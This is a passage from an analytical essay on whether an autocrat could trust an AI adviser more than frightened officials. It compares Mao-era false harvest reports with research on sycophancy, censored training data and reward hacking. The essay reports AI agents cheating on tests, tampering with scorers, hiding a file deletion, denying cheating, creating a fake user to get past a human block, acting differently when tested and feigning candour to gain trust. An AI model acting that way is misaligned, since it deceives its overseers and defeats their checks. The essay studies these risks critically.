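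Harari's least supported claim is that autocrats are easy to manipulate. He says manipulating a paranoid Vladimir Putin or Nicolás Maduro would be "like stealing candy from a baby" for an AI. His evidence is a set of well-known cases in which courtiers succeeded, but historians have less to write about those who failed. Suspicion can also protect a ruler, as when Mao checked General Xu Shiyou's account against the two folk dancers' account.

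### Why a ruler might refuse

Harari himself raises the strongest objection to the idea that dictators will embrace AI. Dictators have always feared subordinates who become more powerful than they are, and Harari thinks a capable AI would be such a subordinate, so he advises them not to rush. A ruler controls officials by frightening them, but he cannot frighten software. He might therefore expect an AI to be honest, but he also could not discipline it in his usual way.

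The ruler could set up a body of experts to supervise the AI, but as SuperSummary explains, institutions strong enough to restrain it might also limit his own power. Similarly, in Egorov and Sonin's model, insecure rulers prefer dull ministers to able ones. By that reasoning, the rulers with most to fear from their own circle would be the most reluctant to consult a highly capable AI.

There is some evidence that ordinary people feel a loss of control when governments use AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) compared people who read about officials handling government tasks alone with people who read about officials helped by AI. Readers of all the AI versions felt this loss strongly. They felt more dependent on the system and less able to assess or contest its decisions. These readers were citizens imagining decisions made about them, whereas a ruler might feel safer because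 he would expect to be able to switch the system off.

A ruler may also want praise more than truth. Stalin suppressed an accurate census in 1937, and a similar ruler could order an AI's makers to change the AI when it displeased him. The makers would have the same reasons to obey that Stalin's statisticians had.

A misinformed ruler may still want the truth in private. Stalin received police reports on the famine of 1932–33 while his government published inflated harvest figures. Peng Dehuai alarmed Mao partly because other leaders might rally to him. A ruler could hear from an AI that his policy had failed without anyone else learning that he had heard it, but he would have to be confident that nobody was reading the record.

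### How bad news earns trust

A ruler can judge a source's honesty, which he cannot see directly, by how often it brings bad news, because frightened officials seldom do. Suppose he thinks a source is equally likely to be candid or frightened, and that a candid source brings bad news half the time and a frightened one 5 per cent of the time. Each bad report then multiplies the odds that the source is candid by ten. One such report raises his confidence in its candour from 50 to 91 per cent, and three raise it to 99.9 per cent.

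That calculation assumes that a source must be either candid or frightened. An adviser that wanted to gain the ruler's trust and use it later would bring bad news as often as a candid one, and the news could be true. The three reports therefore can't show which of these two kinds of adviser the ruler has.

The ruler may also suspect that the source belongs to a hostile faction, which would be eager to tell him that his policies are failing. If a hostile source would bring bad news 90 per cent of the time, each report of bad news makes him trust his source less. The table shows how sure he would be that a source is candid, starting from 50 per cent in each case.

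| Bad reports received | If the alternative is a frightened source | If the alternative is a source imitating candour | If the alternative is a hostile faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 91% | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | 99% | 50% | 24% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 50% | 15% |

This helps explain why Mao held Peng's criticism against him but believed the schoolteacher. A ruler who thinks an AI has no faction would believe its bad news, as Mao believed the schoolteacher's. If he has never considered that it might be imitating candour, he will soon trust it almost completely.

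A more careful ruler would allow for all of these possibilities. Suppose he starts out 50 per cent sure that an adviser is candid, 45 per cent sure that it is merely trying to please him, and 5 per cent sure that it is imitating candour. After three reports of bad news, he can practically rule out that it is trying to please him. His confidence that it is candid has risen to 91 per cent, but the more dangerous possibility, that it is imitating candour, has also become more likely, rising from 5 to 9 per cent.

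More bad news from an AI adviser would not help the ruler tell whether it was honest or deceptive. He would have to check its reports on matters where it could gain by misleading him, and a patient deceiver would tell the truth until such a matter came up.

### Do people think AI is impartial?

The argument that a ruler would trust an AI assumes he would see it as impartial. Experiments published in 2025 and 2026 tested whether ordinary people see AI that way, with mixed results.

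The clearest support comes from *Receptive to AI* (Lu, Tormala and Duhachek, 2025), which reports four experiments with 2,116 people. Participants read a message that contradicted their views on a political issue, which was universal healthcare in two of the experiments. Everyone in an experiment read the same words, but some believed that an AI had written them and others that a person had. Higher scores in the table mean that readers found the source more biased, more informative or more intent on persuading them.

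| Supposed source | Biased | Informative | Intent on persuading |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4.14 | 6.16 | 5.17 |
| Another participant | 4.64 | 5.30 | 5.59 |
| ChatGPT | 4.21 | 6.35 | 5.26 |
| A healthcare expert | 5.06 | 5.82 | 6.54 |

Readers thought the expert was much more intent on persuading them than the AI was, and less informative, although the text was identical. They thought ChatGPT had some bias, but less than a person. In the other two experiments, people were more open to an opposing message when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a social media influencer (on vaccination) or an advocacy group (on gun control). In Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, Tormala attributes this to people's belief that AI has no wish to persuade them, no inherent bias and a great deal of information.

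Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied live advice instead of a single message. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another participant and some with nobody. The study had 572 people, including the advisers. Participants rated the AI as more rational and more trustworthy than the human advisers, by nearly one standard deviation on each measure, a large difference for this kind of experiment.

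Participants also found the AI more inclined to agree with them, and they rated advisers who agreed with them as less manipulative, whether human or AI. Some of the AI's apparent trustworthiness may therefore have been flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), a study of AI systems that side with their users, some participants likewise described the AI as objective or unbiased.

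The greater trust did not change how much people donated. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice, and these differences could be due to chance. But the experiment was a weak test of influence because the AI and the human advisers recommended almost the same amount on average. A third of those who talked to a person doubted that their adviser was human, but excluding them barely changed the ratings of trustworthiness.

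Two studies of health advice suggest the opposite. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) had people who believed a COVID-19 conspiracy theory debate it with a chatbot. They told some participants that it was an AI and others that it was a person, such as a journalist. Participants who knew it was an AI judged it less neutral, by about half a standard deviation. Their belief in the theory fell by 7 points out of 100, compared with 13 points among those who thought they were talking to a person.

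Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, gave 1,502 American adults health advice that supposedly came from a human nurse, an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Participants rated the credibility of the human nurse's advice 3.5 out of 5 and that of each AI source's advice about 3.2. The researchers had expected people to see the AI's advice on a politically sensitive question, whether to freeze one's eggs, as less biased than the nurse's, but people did not.

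The subject matter may explain some of the disagreement. People may want a human when their own health is at stake but an outsider when the subject is party politics. Attitudes may also have changed since Lu and colleagues' experiments, two of which used the names Bard and PaLM 2, Google systems from 2023. Ballot and colleagues suggest that disappointing experiences and bad publicity have made people warier of chatbots.

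None of the participants was a ruler, but some distrusted the human experts available to them. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were sceptical of doctors rated the AI nurse as more competent than other people did. The link was weak, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and did not appear for ChatGPT. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025), in *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, asked 55 Colombian students whether they would consult an AI, a voice assistant, a friend their own age, an adult or a priest in each of 30 situations. Students who trusted people less chose the AI more often. The sample is too small to settle much, but both studies fit the idea that distrust of people makes AI more attractive.

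An AI that is trusted because it seems impartial can lose that trust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, short warnings that ChatGPT favoured the opposing party made it 28 per cent less persuasive. A ruler would have similar reasons to suspect an AI built by a foreign company, which might serve a foreign government, or one built by his own officials, whom he was trying to bypass.

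### Leaders who have consulted AI

In August 2025 Ulf Kristersson, Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens industri that he quite often used AI tools, including ChatGPT, for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done and whether the government should think the opposite. Critics objected that voters had not elected ChatGPT. Kristersson did not suggest that his officials were hiding anything from him.

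Albania's case is closer to Harari's argument. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as the minister for public procurement and promised that it would make government tenders free of corruption. He was offering software to replace officials the public did not trust. But he was worried about bribery rather than frightened officials misinforming him, and he assigned Diella to handle contracts rather than advise him.

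Both men lead elected governments and face a press and an opposition that can contradict them. There seems to be no documented case of any leader, autocratic or not, preferring an AI's advice because he thought his officials were too afraid to tell him the truth.

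## Whether an AI adviser would report more truthfully

An AI adviser would lack an official's fears, but it could still mislead a ruler. It might get its figures from frightened officials, be trained on censored text, learn in training that pleasing answers score well, or misreport its own work.

### False figures as input

An AI system given only the provincial harvest reports of 1958 would have had no more information than Tan Zhenlin did. To do better, it would have needed a figure that did not depend on anyone's claim about the harvest, such as the grain ministry's count of shrinking state stocks. With both sets of figures, it could have compared them in seconds, and no official would have had to risk a career by doing so.

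Economists make a similar comparison using night-time satellite images, because brightness tends to rise with real economic activity and a government can't easily fake it. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) compared reported growth with changes in light in 184 countries from 1992 to 2013, using an index of political freedom to separate democracies from autocracies. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth. Martinez estimates that they overstate yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so a true rate of 2 per cent is reported as 2.7. Over the 21 years of data, a country exaggerating by that much would claim to have grown by 75 per cent when it had grown by 52.

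The gap remained after Martinez allowed for economic structure and level of development. These could lead autocracies to produce less light for the same growth even if they report honestly, for instance because they depend more on mining. The gap was also wider when governments had more reason to exaggerate. Martinez's 2018 draft gives as examples years of low growth, the period before an election, and the years after a country stops qualifying for foreign aid.

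Democracies may exaggerate growth too. Chan and colleagues, in a working paper for the research network CESifo, also used night lights and found that overstating growth by about 1 per cent went with a half a per cent rise in support for the government. Martinez compares autocracies with democracies, so his 35 per cent leaves out any exaggeration common to both, and the full figure could be higher.

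An adviser could combine official growth figures with satellite data on night lights. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, conclude that where official accounts are poor, the best estimate gives roughly equal weight to the official figure and the growth predicted from the lights. If a government reports 8 per cent growth and the prediction from the lights is 4, the best estimate is about 6.

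This method works for whole economies over several years. Mao could have learned little about grain from it, because few Chinese villages had electric light in 1958. Satellites that photograph crops would be more useful to a ruler, though they would not detect grain that was added only on the receipts.

The text an AI system reads can also be one-sided. Free Systems' *AI Is A Shitty Political Advisor*, a newsletter article about an experiment with political advice in Japan, notes that news organisations increasingly block the programs that collect text for AI models, while some campaign websites stay open to them. The models then treat the campaigns' claims as neutral data. Models designed to avoid accusations of bias also tend to repeat political claims without judging them. The imbalance would be worse in an autocracy, where the state's claims are everywhere and no independent press exists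 to dispute them.

### Training on approval

An AI model may present even accurate data in the way its user would like. This tendency to tell users what they want to hear, called sycophancy, comes partly from how developers train models. In one common method, people choose the answer they prefer from several that the model has written to a question. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first to write answers that the second scores highly.

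Suppose raters who see two equally accurate answers choose the one that agrees with them 55 times in 100. The preference is slight, but the training does not correct for it, so the model learns to favor agreement. A government that tuned an adviser to its ruler's reactions would make the problem worse, because the ruler would be the only rater.

Cheng and colleagues (2026, Science) found that, when asked for personal advice, AI models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. An earlier version of the study, Cheng and colleagues (2025), reports two experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI. After talking to a sycophantic model, participants were less willing to repair the relationship and more convinced that they were right. They also rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it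 again. A company that trains its models on user ratings therefore has a commercial reason to keep them sycophantic.

How sycophantic a model appears depends on what researchers measure. Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic of the models compared on a benchmark that tests whether models give way to factual objections, but as the least sycophantic on another benchmark, ELEPHANT.

A sycophantic adviser can mislead without lying. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who reasons perfectly from the evidence a chatbot supplies but can still become dangerously confident in a false belief. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, chatbots that were always sycophantic deluded half of the simulated users. Chandra and colleagues also tried a chatbot that could state only true facts but could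 choose which ones. It misled fewer users, but still misled some.

An adviser could mislead a ruler without saying anything false. Suppose the ruler thinks his farm policy is equally likely to be working or failing, and that 80 counties in 100 have enough food if it is working but only 40 do if it is failing. His adviser truthfully names five counties that have enough. If the ruler assumes that the adviser picked them at random, each one doubles the odds that the policy is working, and after five he is 97 per cent sure of it. But a flattering adviser could name five such counties even if the policy were failing, because he would still have 40 to choose from.

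In 1958 Mao himself helped create a selection of this kind by telling officials to publicise dozens of bumper harvests. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) similarly argues that overly agreeable answers reinforce what users already believe.

### When the user sees through the flattery

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) shows why a ruler who knew his adviser was flattering him could only partly correct for it. In its model, an AI knows more than the user about some fact that matters to the user's decision. The AI's objective rewards accuracy but also how well off the user feels, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. A naive user mistakes the tilt for information. A sophisticated user subtracts the predictable part of the tilt, but still learns less than from an honest adviser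 because the AI's messages vary less with the facts.

A simplified example, with three equally likely harvests, shows the difference.

| Real harvest | What the flattering AI reports | What a naive ruler believes | What a wary ruler can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Middling | Middling | Bad |
| Middling | Good | Good | Middling or good |
| Good | Good | Good | Middling or good |

The wary ruler knows that the AI reports bad and middling harvests as one step better than they were, so he correctly reads "middling" as "bad". But when it reports a good harvest, he can't tell whether the harvest was good or middling, however suspicious he is. The supervisor in Prendergast's "yes men" model has the same difficulty with a human subordinate.

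Another result is that better-informed users receive more informative and less slanted advice, so a ruler with independent figures would get better answers than one who relied on the AI for everything. The distortion also does the most damage when what users want to be true differs from what they think is true. By that logic, flattery would do the most harm to a ruler who hoped for a record harvest but had begun to doubt it, as Mao had by November 1958.

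Egorov and Sonin's result is theoretical, and at least one experiment had a more hopeful result. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), people who consulted a moderately sycophantic AI made less polarised choices, although sycophancy on its own should have pushed them further apart. Only 6 of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed predicted both effects.

The researchers suggest that the AI raised points people had neglected, and that these mattered more than its flattery. Participants also became more certain of their decisions, which suggests they found the conversation informative. The researchers concede that the AI may only have made people think for longer. If the neglected points do explain the result, even a flattering adviser could help a ruler who had heard only one side. But the participants could presumably have found those points elsewhere, while an AI would learn of a famine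 that officials were hiding only if somebody had recorded it.

### Censored text

Language models learn from text, and an autocratic state decides much of what people may publish. For their 2021 study *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts trained the same kind of language software separately on Baidu Baike, an online encyclopedia that operates under Chinese censorship, and on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two versions associated words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives, and the differences carried over into programs built on them.

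Larger models show a similar effect. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2025), Hannah Waight, Yang and colleagues asked commercial models about governments in the languages of many countries. The answers were more favourable to governments of countries with less press freedom. That comparison can't prove that state media caused the difference, so the researchers also further trained a model on text from China's state-coordinated media. It then answered questions about Chinese leaders and institutions more favourably. Commercial models also gave more positive answers about China when asked in Chinese than in English.

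In their 2022 Foreign Affairs essay *Spirals of Delusion*, Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue that autocracies lack the elections and free press that democracies use to correct their leaders' mistakes. They warn that AI is unlikely to provide that correction, because a system trained on data shaped by the regime will tend to confirm what the regime already believes. The ruler then acts on its answers, and his actions shape the next round of data.

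Suppose a government expects disloyalty in one region and sends most of its police there. They make most of their arrests in that region, so a system trained on arrest records reports that it is the most disloyal, and the government sends more police. China's search for hidden grain worked in a similar way. Officials beat villagers until they declared a hoard, which produced new "evidence" that hoards existed.

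The argument is strongest for systems that learn mainly from the regime's own records. A ruler could give his adviser satellite data, secret police reports or foreign text that ordinary citizens are not allowed to read. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, which require services to uphold "core socialist values", cover services offered to the public, so they do not necessarily apply to a private adviser to the leadership. But the people who built an uncensored adviser would be taking a risk each time it contradicted the official line.

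Censoring an AI on some subjects might also make it less truthful about others. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that contaminating only 1 to 5 per cent of a model's training data triggered dishonesty in other areas. That test did not involve state censorship, so it is only weak evidence that a model trained to give false answers about politics might also give false answers about the harvest.

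### Agents that misreport their own work

Companies increasingly use AI systems as agents, which carry out long tasks and then report what they have done. An agent's report can be false for much the same reason as a Soviet factory director's, since both the agent and the director are judged on whether they meet a target. Researchers use "reward hacking" to mean cheating that satisfies a test without doing the job.

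Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test uses 25 scenarios and repeats each version five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

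The table gives results for eight of the 20 models. The results for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
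| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A ruler's choice of model would therefore matter a great deal. Developers also seem able to reduce cheating, since Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated about an eighth as often as its Gemini 3.8 Flash.

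AI agents do not always admit to cheating. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested five models on cybersecurity tasks and counted any action that broke the rules or went beyond the task's scope as cheating. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated without being prompted to, and that most would not admit it when asked. The institute treats its cheating rates as minimums because the AI model it used to detect cheating may have missed some cases.

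Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training on human ratings, gave a wider warning in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises his concern that training rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano described a Claude agent that posted malicious code on GitHub during a test by the same institute. When a human maintainer blocked it, the agent created a fake user to make its request look reasonable. The first secretary of Skopin did something similar in 1960, when he collected more than 60 signatures to discredit a true letter about missing meat.

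The case for distrusting an AI adviser needs only the claim that some models cheat when cheating earns a high score, which the Gray Swan and British tests support. It does not depend on Christiano's view that there is a high risk of AI systems taking over from humans within three years.

### Accurate on what the ruler can check

Training and testing both depend on what people can verify. If graders can check a model's arithmetic but not its judgement of a minister's loyalty, training rewards correct arithmetic and convincing judgements. The model may then become reliable on questions people can check and merely persuasive on those they can't, even if nobody intended this and the model has no plan of its own. A misaligned AI would have a further reason to behave this way, since accurate answers to the checkable questions would earn it trust.

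Suppose a ruler asks an AI adviser 100 questions. He can check 80 of the answers within a month, such as how much steel arrived at a port or what wheat costs abroad. He can't check the other 20, such as whether his defence minister is plotting or whether peasants are hiding grain. The adviser gets all 80 right. If those 80 were a random sample, the ruler could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate was below 3.7 per cent. But they aren't random, because they are the ones on which he would catch a mistake. The adviser could be wrong about all of the other 20 and still have the same record on the answers he checked.

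Checks that the adviser could not predict would help. If it misled the ruler on 4 of the 20 difficult questions and he investigated 5 of them at random, he would have a 72 per cent chance of catching at least one falsehood. This would work for hidden grain, because he could send someone to look, but it would work badly for plots. If he had already arrested the minister on the adviser's word, he might never learn whether there had been a plot, and the minister's confession would be weak evidence.

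An AI adviser might also recognise when it is being checked. Christiano said in Toronto that AI systems can notice when someone is testing them and already adjust to what they think the evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). Village officials did much the same when they moved ripe rice into one field before the inspectors came. Christiano added that an AI working against a government could "play off humans with conflicting goals". That tactic would work well around an autocrat who already suspects his ministers.

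Christiano argued on Patel's podcast (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that better grading would reduce these problems for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligent system.

### What a ruler could do that Mao could not

An AI adviser would not fear prison, so it would lack the main motive behind the false reports after Lushan. It could still misreport, since Soviet directors inflated their output figures for bonuses, and AI agents cheat even when nobody threatens them.

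A ruler could also test an AI adviser in ways that would never have worked on a county secretary. Egorov and Sonin show that varying the preferences and prior beliefs a user states makes it possible to measure how far an AI's answers follow the facts, even when nobody can alter the facts themselves. The ruler could have his staff ask about the same harvest many times, sometimes posing as supporters of the policy and sometimes as critics. If the estimate rose by 30 per cent whenever the questioner hoped for a large crop, he would know that the answers were skewed towards what users wanted to hear. Nobody could have questioned Lu Xianwen in Xinyang while posing as two different people. The staff would have to disguise who was asking, though, because a system that recognised the test might answer more carefully than usual.

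An AI agent also leaves a fuller record than an official does. Larionov's telephone calls to his district secretaries in Ryazan left no record like an agent's logs. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived somebody. In 5 cases the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. But no agent effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. The collection covers only incidents that METR knows about, so it would not include an agent that successfully concealed its actions.

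The ruler could also consult several models from rival companies, and even rival countries. If three models were each right 80 per cent of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, the majority would be right almost 90 per cent of the time. But their mistakes would often be related, because the models learn from much of the same text and would receive the same official figures. All 22 provinces whose reports survive for 1958 exaggerated their harvests, so a majority vote among them would have confirmed a record harvest.

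Rival models might also copy one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw an AI reviewer reject it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

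China's communes behaved similarly in the summer of 1958, when each published record encouraged the next. A ruler with several AI advisers would do best to keep them from seeing one another's answers. That would leave only the cheating that agents do unprompted. A third of the agents in Vaid's first round cheated this way, although they were taking coding-style tests with a visible check to beat, not giving advice.

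All of these checks depend on officials to disguise the questions, read the logs and send an inspector to the village. In an autocracy, those officials can lose their posts or go to prison. If they found that the adviser exaggerated the success of the ruler's favourite policy, they would have to tell him that the machine was wrong and the policy was failing. They might well keep the finding to themselves, as Xue Muqiao in effect advised his statisticians to do in 1958.
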